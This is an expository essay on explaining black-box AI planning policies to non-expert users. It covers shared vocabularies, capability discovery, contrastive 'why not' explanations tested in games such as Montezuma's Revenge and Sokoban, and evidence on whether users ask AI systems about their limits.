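# Explaining black-box AI policies to non-expert users: shared vocabularies and what systems can do

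## What a black-box policy is, and why its actions mean little to a user

Explainable AI research tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to the people who use or oversee them. Many early methods explained single decisions, such as the label a neural network gives a photograph. But a robot or a game-playing program makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that a method built for single decisions can show which inputs led to one action, but not how that action serves the system's longer-term aim or how the system would deal with the consequences.

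An AI system's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A policy is a black box if people can watch the system act but cannot read the rule, for example because it is encoded in a neural network's weights or because the manufacturer keeps it private. The system's primitive actions are the smallest choices it can make, such as keystrokes in a game or motor commands in a robot. A user can read a complete and accurate log of these actions without learning what the system can achieve.

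Systems whose logs are in English have a similar problem. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that software agents such as Claude Code and Codex now run for hours or days and produce free-form text that people struggle to interpret at scale. It proposes a shared vocabulary for researchers, designers and deployment engineers. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) argues that existing approaches mostly serve debugging and monitoring and neglect explanation for end users.

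### A game with five keys

*Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2022) uses a small game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*. The hero, Link, is on a grid with walls, a monster named Ganon, a key and a door. Link must defeat Ganon and get the key, in either order, then leave by the door. Ganon never moves, but Link loses by walking into Ganon's cell.

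The system controls Link with five keyboard keys. W, A, S and D stand for up, left, down and right, and each can either move Link or turn him. W moves Link one cell up if he already faces up and the cell above is free. If he faces any other way, W only turns him to face up. The fifth, E, picks up the key in the game when Link is beside it, and defeats the monster Ganon when Link is beside Ganon and facing him.

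A state is a complete description of the game at one moment, including the cell each thing occupies and the direction Link faces. *S* is the set of all states, and *A* is the set of five keys. The rules define a function *T*: *S* × *A* → *S*, which takes a state and a key and returns the next state. The same key in the same state always has the same result. A goal is a set of states, for example all those in which Link has escaped. The policy is a function Π: *S* → *A* that returns a key for every state, chosen so that the game eventually reaches a goal state.

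A simulator is a program that runs *T*. An outsider can use it to set the game to a chosen state, hand control to the policy and watch what happens. Verma and colleagues ask a developer only for the running system and a compatible simulator, not the source code. They argue that this would let companies submit their software for assessment while keeping it private.

The policy outputs a string of keystrokes, such as W, W, D, D, W, W, W, D, D, D, while a user looking at the same screen thinks something like "Link is next to Ganon". Verma and colleagues give two reasons why such strings tell a user little. Keystrokes are too fine-grained, and they show only the choices open to the system, whereas what it can accomplish depends on its planning and learning. The second reason is more fundamental, because a patient user could overcome the first.

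### From detailed states to the user's descriptions

A predicate expresses a thought of that kind as a statement, with blanks for objects, that is true or false in any given state. The user's concept vocabulary for the Zelda-like game has seven predicates: an object is at a location, a location holds a wall, a location is clear, Link has the key, Link has escaped, Ganon is alive, and Link is next to something (Ganon, the key or the door). A program checks each predicate by running a small test on the detailed state.

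The test for a word can be less precise than the word's usual meaning. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that a vocabulary can be inaccurate, and give an example from a world of toy blocks. Under their rule, block a is "on" block b if a is higher and the two share the same horizontal coordinates. The top block of a stack of three is therefore "on" the bottom one, which few people would say.

Predicates can describe an action through its precondition, which must hold beforehand, and its effect, which lists what changes. Anything the effect doesn't list stays the same. This format comes from STRIPS, a 1971 planning program, and planning researchers still use its descendants, chiefly the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). The description that Verma and colleagues obtained for defeating the monster Ganon has this form. Its precondition is that the player is in one cell, the monster is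 in another, the monster is alive, and the player is next to it. Its effect is that the monster is no longer alive or in its cell, the cell is empty, and the player is no longer next to the monster.

An abstraction connects the two levels. It is a function *f*: *S* → *D* that takes a detailed state and returns the set of predicates true in it, where *D* is the set of all descriptions the function can return. Every description therefore fits at least one detailed state, and usually several. For instance, none of the seven predicates describes which way Link is facing, so states that differ only in that have the same description. The inverse, *f*⁻¹(*d*), is the set of all detailed states that fit the description *d*.

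In an invented example, cell 2 is to the right of cell 1, and Ganon stands in cell 3, directly above cell 2. "Next to" means that two cells share a side. Link starts in cell 1, facing up, and the policy presses D, D, W, E, D.

| Detailed state | Key just pressed | Link's cell | Link faces | Ganon | Description in the user's predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | none | 1 | up | alive | Link in cell 1; Ganon alive in cell 3 |
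| s1 | D | 1 | right | alive | the same |
| s2 | D | 2 | right | alive | Link in cell 2, next to Ganon; Ganon alive in cell 3 |
| s3 | W | 2 | up | alive | the same |
| s4 | E | 2 | up | defeated | Link in cell 2; Ganon not alive; cell 3 clear |
| s5 | D | 2 | right | defeated | the same |

Removing the repetitions reduces the six detailed states to three abstract ones, with two changes between them. A person would call the changes "Link went up to Ganon" and "Link defeated Ganon". Comparing each description with the next gives a first draft of the effects. Between s3 and s4, "cell 3 is clear" becomes true, while "Ganon is alive", "Ganon is in cell 3" and "Link is next to Ganon" become false.

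The user's description is identical in s2 and s3, yet pressing E defeats Ganon in s3 and fails in s2, because in s2 Link is facing the wrong way. No rule about the E key, written in these seven predicates, can be right in both states. The statement "Link can defeat Ganon from here" is right in both, since a competent policy turns Link first if it has to. Describing what the policy can bring about, without mentioning keys, is easier for the reader and is also the only way to be accurate in this vocabulary.

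Srivastava, Russell and Pinto, in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, study what happens when an abstraction drops a predicate that matters. In one example, a robot can pick up and place blocks, but the abstraction omits whether a block is in the gripper. "Place the block at location 2" then sometimes moves the block and sometimes does nothing, depending on whether the robot picked it up earlier, and a user can't tell from the description which will happen. Similarly, a household robot empties a dishwasher using a plan that tracks the position of every dish but ignores their exact shapes. It tries to pick up a plate when a spatula blocks every path to it. An explanation based on that plan would be wrong, even though it would be easy to read.

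### Words for actions, words for situations, and beliefs

Communication between a user and a system can fail in three ways, and a method that fixes one may not fix the others.

The user and the policy may have different terms for actions. The user says "defeat Ganon", but no single key means that. A dictionary wouldn't help either, because the keys needed depend on the state: E from s3, W then E from s2, and D, D, W, E from s0.

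The user and the system may have different terms for situations. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, call this a vocabulary mismatch. They ask the user for a list of concepts, such as being on a ladder or next to a skull in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, and train a classifier for each one to detect from the system's internal state whether the concept holds. In their examples, the user and the system share the action names "move left" and "attack", so the method only needs to translate situations. *Bridging the Human-Agent Representation Gap for Decision-Making Explanations in Autonomous Robots* (2025) addresses the same mismatch outside games, among operators who plan missions for underwater vehicles. The planner's representation often lacks concepts that are useful to them. Adding certain concepts of space and time let operators use them in questions, and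 the answers became more relevant, though the evidence comes from a qualitative study.

Finally, a system and its user may use the same terms but hold different beliefs. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple. To carry a block elsewhere, the robot picks up the block, tucks, moves, and puts the block down. A bystander sees no point in the tuck. Both the robot's model and the bystander's include the action "move", but only the robot's requires a tucked hand and a crouched posture for it. The bystander also does not know that tucking lowers the torso. Correcting one of these three differences is enough. Once the bystander accepts that moving requires a tucked hand, the robot's four-step plan is optimal in the bystander's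 model too, and the tuck no longer looks odd.

Model reconciliation is the general form of that repair. It applies when a plan is optimal in the robot's model but not in the human's. An explanation is a set of changes to the human's model, each of which brings it closer to the robot's. The explanation is complete if the plan is optimal in the corrected model. Chakraborti and colleagues search for the smallest complete set, changing one fact at a time. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later book, describes the model to be corrected more precisely as the human's estimate of the robot's model.

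An explanation can be "complete" in this sense and still omit relevant facts. After the correction, the bystander still does not know that the torso must be low. Chakraborti and colleagues recognise that the remaining differences between the models could later undo an explanation, and they define a stricter kind that prevents this but requires more facts. They also assume that the robot has access to the human's model in PDDL, and that the human can plan as well as the robot. The first assumption obscures the two vocabulary problems. "Moving requires a tucked hand" can correct only a person who already knows the terms "moving" and "tucked hand". The Zelda equivalent, "W requires that Link face up", does not help someone who does not think about the game in terms of keys.

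In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) call the missing step vocabulary reconciliation. It covers adding the user's concepts to the system's vocabulary, teaching the user new ones, and correcting cases where the two use the same word for different things. They insist that the shared symbols must already mean something to people, since there is no reason to expect the abstractions a system develops for its own efficiency to match human ones. Baier and colleagues find that, despite its age, even plain model reconciliation has very rarely been applied to reinforcement learning, in which systems learn their policies by trial and error.

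A user can also know a command's name without knowing what the command does. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (Verma, Karia and Srivastava, 2023) describes a hypothetical café robot that accepts the command "pick-item", with a place and an item filled in. The user knows the command, because a robot has to reveal its commands to be usable, but doesn't know its requirements or possible results. The robot's arm must be empty, its battery must have charge, and the robot and item must be in the same place. Even then, the robot ends up holding the item only seven times in ten. Two times in ten it loses its charge, and one time in ten nothing changes. The Fetch's bystander had a wrong belief about "move", whereas the café customer may have no belief about "pick-item" beyond the name's suggestion that the robot will pick up the item.

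### The same keys, different capabilities

Verma and colleagues use "capability" to mean a change in the world that a system can bring about through its own planning or learned behaviour, such as defeating Ganon or picking up the key. Primitive actions are the choices a system has before it learns anything. Two systems with the same primitive actions can have different capabilities, so a program that presses the five keys at random has the same actions as an expert player but can't do everything the expert can.

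In a less extreme case, they tested two kinds of player on the same games. One used a standard search algorithm, A*, which could search exhaustively for a route from any state to any other. The other followed a policy that the researchers had written by hand. The hand-written policies failed on many of the testing program's requests for a route between two given states, because the states along the route did not fit the way the policy played. Both kinds of player had the same keys and rules, so a user who had studied only the keys would have expected the same results from both.

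A system's capabilities can also change while its commands stay the same. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) describes a planetary rover with a command for sampling rock. Before a software update, the command works whenever the battery is at least half full, but afterwards it works only when the battery is full. The command's name and arguments are unchanged, so mission planners who rely on the old behaviour would collect fewer samples than planned without knowing why.

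Watching the rover may not reveal the loss either, because a system that has lost an ability may stop entering the situations in which it used that ability, leaving no failure in its log. To find the change, someone has to ask what happens when the rover is told to sample with its battery half full. The updated rover completes none of the plan, and its state doesn't change. Nayyar and colleagues automate such questions, so that a program can find what has changed without re-examining the whole system. *Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025), more recent work from the same university, extends descriptions of this kind to black-box systems such as foundation models and includes a probability for each possible outcome.

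### The argument for describing capabilities unasked

The rover's planners could have learned of the change with one question, if they had thought to ask it. Verma and colleagues open their paper with a similar but more general argument. They present it in a few sentences as motivation, and its conclusion is partly implicit in the algorithm they then build. The argument has the following steps.

1. Most methods for explaining what a system does answer the user's questions on the assumption that user and system already share an action vocabulary.
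2. Most non-experts hesitate to ask questions about a new AI tool.
3. Non-experts often do not know which questions would reveal a system's capabilities and safe limits, that is, the conditions under which it does what people expect of it without unacceptable effects.
4. Therefore an assessor, a program that tests the system on the user's behalf, should discover the system's capabilities and describe them in the user's terms without waiting for a question.

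The support for these steps is uneven. Verma and colleagues cite four works for the assumption of a shared action vocabulary, two of them broad surveys, but give no count, so "most" is only a fair impression of the field. The Fetch example and the action names in *Montezuma's Revenge* do fit the assumption. The claim about hesitation rests on one citation, Mou and Xu's 2017 comparison of people's first interactions with humans and with AI. The claim that people do not know what to ask has no citation, and it is milder in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's 2022 notice of the same paper, *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents*, where users "may not know which questions to ask".

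The case for discovering a system's capabilities without waiting for users to ask depends mostly on that last claim, that non-experts don't know what to ask. Even if they were willing to ask, they would still miss the system's limits if they asked about the wrong things, so the case would hold. But if they knew what to ask and were only shy, a friendlier interface might be enough, and the case would be much weaker.

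The conclusion also depends on what the user's words can express. In their proofs, Verma and colleagues assume that the predicates suffice to describe the capability, and that the system can get from any detailed state to any other that shares its description. The Zelda vocabulary has no word for the direction Link faces, but this omission does not violate the assumptions because Link can always turn on the spot. If he could not, a description of "defeat Ganon" using the same seven predicates would sometimes fail, and the user would have no word for the reason.

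## Answering "why not do this instead?" in the user's terms

People who ask why a system did something usually have an alternative in mind. Someone watching the Zelda-like game may ask "Why did Link defeat Ganon?" and mean "instead of walking past him". Then the answer is that Link can't win while Ganon is alive. That answer doesn't help if the viewer means "instead of getting the key first". A better one might be that Ganon was closer.

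Questions like these are contrastive, meaning they have the form "Why P instead of Q?", where P (the fact) is what happened and Q (the foil) is the alternative the questioner has in mind. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining reinforcement learning, notes that the same fact has different explanations depending on the foil.

A foil also shortens the answer. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. One of them fetches coffee from a kitchen (which requires a staff card), a colleague's office or a shop. When asked why it got its own staff card, it gives six reasons, including that the colleague was out and that it prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. When asked why it got its own card instead of borrowing someone else's, it gives two reasons, that its own card was available and that it prefers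 to use its own. Winikoff repeated the comparison on 1,000 randomly generated decision trees. Beyond about ten reasons, full answers could keep growing while the typical contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length.

The coffee program already reasons in terms that people understand. A black-box policy doesn't, so someone has to translate.

### Asking when instead of why

*Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presents an early translation method that does not use foils. It lets a robot describe its policy and answer questions from human co-workers. The method works with hand-written control code and with learned policies, including those stored in neural networks. To a question such as "When do you do X?", the robot answers with a logical formula that uses high-level concepts to specify the states in which it chooses X.

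In the Zelda-like game, the answer to "When do you press E?" might be "when Link is next to Ganon and Ganon is alive, or when Link is next to the key". This summarizes many states compactly but not quite accurately, because the policy presses W first if Link is facing the wrong way. It also gives no reason, so a user who wonders why Link didn't just walk through Ganon can't learn from it what would have happened.

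### Running the alternative

Sreedharan and colleagues designed their method to answer questions like "why not do this instead?" The system's internal states can be pixels, memory bytes or anything else, but the method needs a model of the task that a program can sample from. A simulator is enough if it also gives each action's cost and returns a special failure state, ⊥, for any action that is impossible or breaks a hard constraint, such as a safety rule.

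1. Users list their concepts, and a program trains a classifier for each one on example states in which the concept does and doesn't hold.
2. The system shows its plan, and the user proposes a foil, which is a different sequence of actions.
3. The system runs the foil in its own model. If the foil fails, the system looks for a missing precondition. If the foil works but costs more than the plan, the system looks for the concept that makes it expensive.

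Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that if a foil turns out to be as good as the plan or better, the system could switch to it.

Their main example comes from *Montezuma's Revenge*. The hero, Panama Joe, starts on the highest platform and has to reach a key. In the system's plan, he goes down to the lowest level, jumps over a skull, and continues to the key, at a total cost of 20. A user might propose that Joe move left through the skull instead, or that he attack it, an action the researchers added to the game for illustration. The model immediately shows that moving left fails and that attacking costs more than jumping. The system could replay either result on screen, but users might still not see which feature of the scene caused it.

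### Finding the missing precondition

When a foil fails, the program finds the first action that failed and the state it failed in. It lists every concept absent from that state, since any of them could be the missing precondition. Then it samples other states and tries the same action in each. If the action works in a state where a listed concept is absent, that concept can't be a precondition, so the program removes it from the list. If *H* is the set of remaining candidates and *f*(*s*) is the set of concepts true in state *s*, the program replaces *H* with *H* ∩ *f*(*s*) each time the action works in a sampled state *s*.

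In an invented example, "move left" fails on the lowest level, where the skull is just to Joe's left. Three of the user's concepts are absent from that state. The program then finds two states where "move left" works.

| Concept absent when "move left" failed | Sample 1: top platform, no key, no skull nearby | Sample 2: lowest level, key in hand, skull to the right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the key | absent | present | struck out after sample 1 |
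| On the top platform | present | absent | struck out after sample 2 |
| No skull on the left | present | present | remains |

The system explains that Joe can't move left because there is a skull on his left. If several preconditions are missing, the system gives only one, because research on human explanation suggests that people prefer selective answers. If no concept remains, the system reports that the vocabulary is incomplete.

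Some foils run without failing but never reach the goal. The researchers handle these by adding an imaginary last action that works only in goal states. The foil then fails at that action, and the same search finds what was missing.

The program samples only near the plan and the foil, by taking random walks from states along them. Sreedharan and Kambhampati show why this matters in *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*. Across the whole game, Joe can move left if there is no skull next to him or if he has a sword. A sample of Joe walking through a skull with a sword would therefore rule out "no skull on the left", even though it is the right answer for this user. Joe can't get a sword on the first screen, so sampling only there gives the simpler rule. The rule is true where the user asked about it, but a user who applies it to later screens will be wrong.

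### An alternative that works but costs more

If the foil reaches the goal at a higher cost, there is no failed action to explain. The user needs to know which feature of the situation makes the foil expensive, and a complete list of costs in every state would be far too long. The method instead gives a lower bound, which the researchers call an abstract cost. For a set of concepts *K* and an action *a*, it is the lowest cost of *a* in any state where all the concepts in *K* hold:

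cost*(*K*, *a*) = min { cost(*s*, *a*) : *K* ⊆ *f*(*s*) }

For the user who wanted Joe to attack, the answer is that attacking when a skull is on the left costs at least 500. The system's whole plan costs 20, so the user doesn't need to know what the other actions in their alternative cost to see that it is worse.

A longer foil may need bounds for several actions. The program first allows one concept per action and picks the concept that gives the highest bound for each step of the foil. If the bounds add up to more than the plan's cost, it stops and reports them. Otherwise it allows two concepts per action, then three, until the total is high enough or it has used the whole vocabulary. The search is greedy, so it may miss a shorter explanation.

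The claim that an attack costs "at least 500" may be false because it is based on samples. The program reports the lowest cost among the states it sampled, and an attack could cost less in a rare state it missed. Sampling creates a similar risk in the search for preconditions, where an irrelevant concept stays on the list if it happens to hold in every successful sample.

### How sure the system can be

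Sreedharan and colleagues therefore attach a probability to each explanation. Let *q* be the probability, before a new sample, that a concept is a precondition of the action, and let *r* be the share of all states in which the concept holds. The program then finds a state in which the action works and the concept is present. If the concept is a precondition, it had to be present. If it isn't, it would be present with probability *r*, as in any other state. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

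*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*)

Suppose *q* is 0.5. One such sample raises the probability to 0.91 if the concept holds in a tenth of all states, but only to 0.53 if it holds in nine-tenths of them. Finding a common concept in a successful state is weak evidence, because the concept would probably have been there anyway.

This greatly affected the results for *Montezuma's Revenge*. On the first screen, the correct preconditions were all negative: not on a rope, not on the left ledge, no skull on the left. Such concepts hold almost everywhere. The rarest concept in the researchers' vocabulary held in 0.05% of states, so its negation held in 99.95%, and one sample would raise a probability of 0.5 to only 0.5001. The lowest confidence that the paper reports for a correct answer is 0.511. (Its appendix gives an average of 0.504 for the three first-screen foils, which doesn't quite fit, but both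 figures are close to a coin toss.)

The program still picked the right concept, because it had eliminated all the others after about 100 samples. The formula calculates confidence for each concept separately, so eliminating the other concepts doesn't raise it. That is reasonable if the true precondition may be missing from the vocabulary, but it makes the confidence score hard to use. The researchers intend the system to withhold any explanation whose confidence is below a threshold, and a threshold of 0.6 would have suppressed correct answers about the first screen.

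The classifiers also make mistakes. Under the strict rule, a single wrong "absent" can eliminate the correct concept, as happened in the *Montezuma's Revenge* tests with some of the less accurate classifiers. The version the researchers used for their results treats each classifier's output as noisy evidence and discards a concept only when its probability falls below 0.01.

The formula assumes that an irrelevant concept is as common in states where the action works as it is elsewhere. The researchers checked this in one variant of the puzzle game Sokoban and found differences of at most 0.018. The corresponding assumption about costs held less well, with differences of up to about 0.11. For simplicity, they also treated the concepts as independent, but they didn't test this because many of the concepts people suggested plainly overlapped.

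### Collecting the concepts, and the results

In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target. Sreedharan and colleagues made two variants with hidden rules. The first has a switch that the player should turn on before pushing the box. Pushing with the switch off ends the game in one version and costs 10 instead of 1 in another. The second variant has pink cells, and pushing the box from a pink cell costs 10.

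Graduate students unfamiliar with the research played these games in a web browser and then described the concepts they thought mattered for particular actions. Six participants produced 25 distinct concepts for the switch variant, and seven produced 38 for the pink-cell variant. The researchers merged duplicates, left out answers that described strategies rather than situations, and dropped a few concepts they couldn't interpret. They kept 18 concepts for the switch variant and 32 for the pink-cell variant, mainly those that occurred often enough in play to provide training examples.

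The researchers wrote a script to recognise each concept and used it to generate the examples, typically about 200 positive ones per concept, so the participants didn't have to label any states. This was practical in a small grid world, but it would be harder for a concept like "the customer looks impatient". For larger tasks, the researchers suggest building a shared database of common concepts, so that no single user has to supply them all. Users may also differ in which explanations work for them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes later work by Soni that sorts users into types and learns, for each type, a function for judging whether an explanation works.

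The researchers chose the concepts for *Montezuma's Revenge* themselves, ten for each of two screens, so only the Sokoban results test a vocabulary that came from other people.

| Game | Source of concepts | Concepts used, before adding negations | Average classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | the researchers | 10 per screen | 99.72% |
| Sokoban with a switch | six participants | 18 | 99.46% |
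| Sokoban with pink cells | seven participants | 32 | 99.34% |

The program found the correct explanation for every foil. *Montezuma's Revenge* had four foils, including moving left into the skull and walking off a ledge instead of using the ladder, and the search took fewer than 500 samples for each. In Sokoban, average confidence was 0.9996 for the switch variant and 0.998 for the pink-cell variant. Participants in a user study mostly preferred these explanations to being told only the failed action or its cost.

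These are good results on a small test. The researchers made up all the foils while playing the games, and for each one they knew the correct answer and had a concept for it in the vocabulary. The results show that the search works when the vocabulary contains the right concept, but not how often a real user's vocabulary would contain it or how often a real user's question would fit the format.

A correct explanation may still leave the user's question unanswered. Sreedharan and Kambhampati distinguish between explaining why one option is better than another and explaining how the system reached its decision. This method does only the first, because it compares the plan and the foil in the model without examining how the policy chose. If the policy doesn't follow the model, an explanation that is correct about the game can still mislead users about the system. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge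 that users could then trust the system more than they should.

### Foils in the user's own words

The method assumes that the foil, the alternative the user asks about, is a sequence of the system's own actions. This works in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where player and program use the same action names, but where those names differ, the method doesn't translate the user's terms into the system's.

In the Zelda-like game, a user can ask why the policy pressed W instead of E. But the method can't run "Why not get the key first?" as a foil, because getting the key is not one of the five actions. The user would have to work out the keystrokes, including the turns, and a mistake could make a good idea fail. The system would then correctly explain why those keystrokes failed, and the user might conclude that Link can't get the key first.

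Sreedharan and colleagues list this assumption among the method's limits. They suggest that the system could learn the user's action words much as it learns concepts. Sreedharan and Kambhampati give the example of a robot whose joint movements a person thinks of as "picking up" and "putting down". The person would label recordings of the robot or demonstrate each action, and a classifier would learn which movements belong to which action. Both papers present this as an extension and don't test it.

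More recent work lets users state foils in ordinary language. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, use language models to answer questions about a learned policy that controls the pumps in a system of four water tanks. An engineer can ask what would happen if the controller were more "conservative". The language model turns that word into a smoothing factor *α*, and a program recalculates the pump voltages one step at a time:

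new voltage = previous new voltage + *α* × (original voltage − previous new voltage)

If the policy's voltages were 4, 8 and 8 and *α* is 0.5, the more conservative sequence is 4, 6 and 7. A simulator runs this sequence, and the engineer can compare the resulting water levels with the original ones. The engineer can also propose a different rule, such as a pump that is either on or off, and the system writes code for it. With GPT-4.1, the system matched 96.7% of questions to the right explanation tool. That figure doesn't measure whether *α* = 0.5 is what the engineer meant by "conservative". If the system misread the word, its explanation would be clear but would answer a question the engineer didn't ask.

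Language-model agents have a similar problem with actions, even when their output is in English. In a game with numbered choices, option 2 may be brave in one scene and cowardly in the next, so "What if it had picked 2?" has no stable meaning. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) therefore describes the alternative by what the choice means, such as whether it is brave. Its method doesn't need access to the model's internals.

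### Who thinks of the alternative

The method also depends on the user to think of a foil and spell out every step. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes an approach in which the user only has to name the change, and the planner works out the other steps. A program turns the user's question into a constraint, the planner looks for a plan that satisfies it, and the explanation compares that plan with the original. This requires a planner that accepts new constraints, so it does not work with a fixed policy, which returns the same action as before.

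Users often ask "Why did you do that?" without stating the alternative they have in mind (the foil), so the system has to guess it. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) gives the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks "because that's where the money is". His answer explains why he robbed banks instead of other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

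Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people make this guess. They showed 15 short scenes to 200 participants in four groups. One group read a question, such as "Why did Sally open the window?", and chose the contrast that the questioner had in mind. The other three groups judged what might happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead matched the chosen contrasts best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for what might happen next and 0.62 for closeness. People seem to work backwards from the outcome to what would have been less surprising.

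Language models did this less reliably. Llama 3.1 70B's most common choice matched people's on 12 of the 15 scenes, and GPT-5.2's matched on 10. Two small models' choices matched on 6 and 5. Newer models may do better, but an assistant that guesses the foil without checking can make Sutton's mistake.

When the user doesn't state a foil, Winikoff's program finds all the alternatives the agent could have chosen at that point and keeps any reason that bears on at least one of them. This makes the answer longer but less likely to omit what the user wanted. Guessing the wrong foil can leave out useful information. In one scenario from Winikoff's study of 104 people, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation addressed why it hadn't tossed the pancake instead. It therefore left out that the pancake was ready to flip, and participants preferred the full explanation.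 Winikoff thinks few of them had tossing in mind, and recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

Another option is to find the foil through conversation. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) draws on Hilton's (1990) argument that explaining something, unlike identifying its cause, requires an exchange between people. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) use several language-model agents to hold such an exchange about a plan, including about conflicting goals.

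*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having a language model come up with the alternatives. In its tests on simulated traffic, a user asks, for example, "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" The language model queries the simulator about what would have happened if vehicle 0 had stayed in its lane, or if vehicle 1 had not been there. It uses the results to make further queries, for up to ten rounds, and then writes an explanation. The model proposes manoeuvres by name, such as "change left" or "stop", and the simulator converts them into steering and acceleration. The user therefore doesn't need to supply an alternative or know the system's primitive actions.

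Across five language models, explaining the scene with a simulator rather than without one raised the average correctness score by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale. Another language model gave the scores, with no human judges. The true gain is probably smaller, because the researchers used the best-scoring explanation from all the rounds with the simulator, while the comparison had only one attempt.

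The language models struggled when another driver behaved irrationally. They seemed to assume that everyone on the road follows the rules, and never used the simulator to test what would happen if someone didn't. They also struggled when a vehicle was hidden from view, even though their instructions mentioned this possibility. They either missed the hidden vehicle's influence or treated every vehicle except the one in the question as hidden.

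## Why non-experts miss the questions that reveal limits

A contrastive explanation starts with a question, so a limit that nobody asks about stays hidden, however good the method for answering is. Verma and colleagues give two reasons for users' silence, hesitation and not knowing what to ask. These are easy to confuse because the user says nothing in either case.

### Do people hesitate to ask?

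Verma and colleagues support their point about hesitation with a study of small talk, Mou and Xu's *The media inequality* (2017). It compared how people come across in a first chat with a chatbot and in a first chat with another person. The chatbot was Microsoft's Little Ice, which has the persona of a lively, sometimes naughty 17-year-old girl. Six users of the Chinese messaging service WeChat each provided transcripts of their first conversation with Little Ice and their first conversation with an ordinary acquaintance, both held before they knew of the study. Then 245 people each read one user's pair of transcripts and rated that user's personality on seven-point scales, without knowing that one of the partners was a chatbot.

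On average, the users seemed less open with Little Ice than with a person (3.87 compared with 4.10), less extroverted (3.79 compared with 4.21) and more neurotic (3.98 compared with 3.69). The largest gap was in what Mou and Xu call self-disclosure, which averaged 3.30 with Little Ice and 4.03 with a person.

None of these scales measures how many questions users asked. "Openness" here is the personality trait, which the questionnaire measured with statements about things like having a vivid imagination. The self-disclosure scale may not measure the user's own disclosure, because the one item that Mou and Xu quote is about whether people frequently tell the user about themselves. A user could score low on it simply because Little Ice had little to say about itself. Ratings of control over the conversation, which is perhaps closer to taking the lead and asking things, did not differ significantly.

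The study also had only six chatbot users, although it had 245 raters, and one of the six seemed no less open with the chatbot than with a person.

Even a larger study of this kind would not settle the matter, because Little Ice is a companion, not a tool. Mou and Xu suggest that people may have held back because they had no goal in the conversation, whereas someone trying a new tool usually has one. Talking to an AI system is also different from asking about it, so a person who feels silly chatting with a robot can still ask a shop assistant what the robot can't do.

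Mou and Xu mention an experiment with a stronger design, by Shechtman and Horowitz (2003). Participants used more words, talked for longer and made about four times as many statements about the relationship when they believed their partner was a person than when they believed it was a computer. People do seem to hold back with machines, or at least they did in 2003. But people who say fewer friendly things to a computer don't necessarily ask it fewer questions, and Mou and Xu warned against drawing conclusions from the technology of their day.

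By 2026, people who take part in studies of AI showed little reluctance to ask AI systems for things. Of 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 43% used chatbots several times a day and only one had never used one. About four in five used AI for information or explanations at least a few times a week. Answers varied more for personal advice, where one would most expect embarrassment. 45% asked for it at least a few times a week, while 12% never did. But almost all the participants had already used chatbots, so these figures can't rule out that people hesitate when they first start.

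Records of actual conversations also support this. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, quote OpenAI's worldwide figures, in which 42.1% of interactions seek information or advice and 39.8% ask ChatGPT to produce something. In their own sample of 37,845 Australian conversations, only 13.9% sought information or advice. Most of the rest were instructions to write, translate or code, and the sample came from a free service whose users had agreed to let researchers collect their chats, so the lower share isn't a sign that Australians are shy about using ChatGPT.

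The claim that most non-experts hesitate has little support. The cited study measured something else, and present-day use gives no particular reason to believe the claim.

### Questions about the system itself are rare

Studies of chatbot use seldom separate questions about a subject, such as tax law, from questions about what the chatbot gets wrong on that subject. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of publicly shared conversations with five chatbots, uses the same list of topics as Ma and colleagues. The list includes questions about the model's capabilities or characteristics. The examples printed in *ShareChat* include questions about who made the model, how many languages it speaks and whether it has feelings, but none about where it fails.

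Both studies group questions about the model under "other/unknown", so neither gives a figure for them. In the Australian data, writing, seeking information, self-expression, practical guidance and technical help account for nearly 94% of the conversations. Questions about the model must make up less than the remaining 6% or so, which also includes images and requests that made no sense. This count would miss some questions, however, because each request gets a single label. If a user asks "can you read handwriting?" during a translation job, the question would probably appear under translation.

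*Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) reports that, in Twitter posts that included chatbot prompts, 2.0% of the prompts asked about the chatbot's system, a category that covers its operations, development and limitations. Another 2.2% asked about its thinking. People probably post the prompts that got a striking answer, so the share in everyday use could be higher or lower.

A low share needn't be a problem, because one good question on the first day might be enough, and a user can also read the manual or ask a friend. It matters more whether the people who do ask about a system ask the questions that would reveal its limits.

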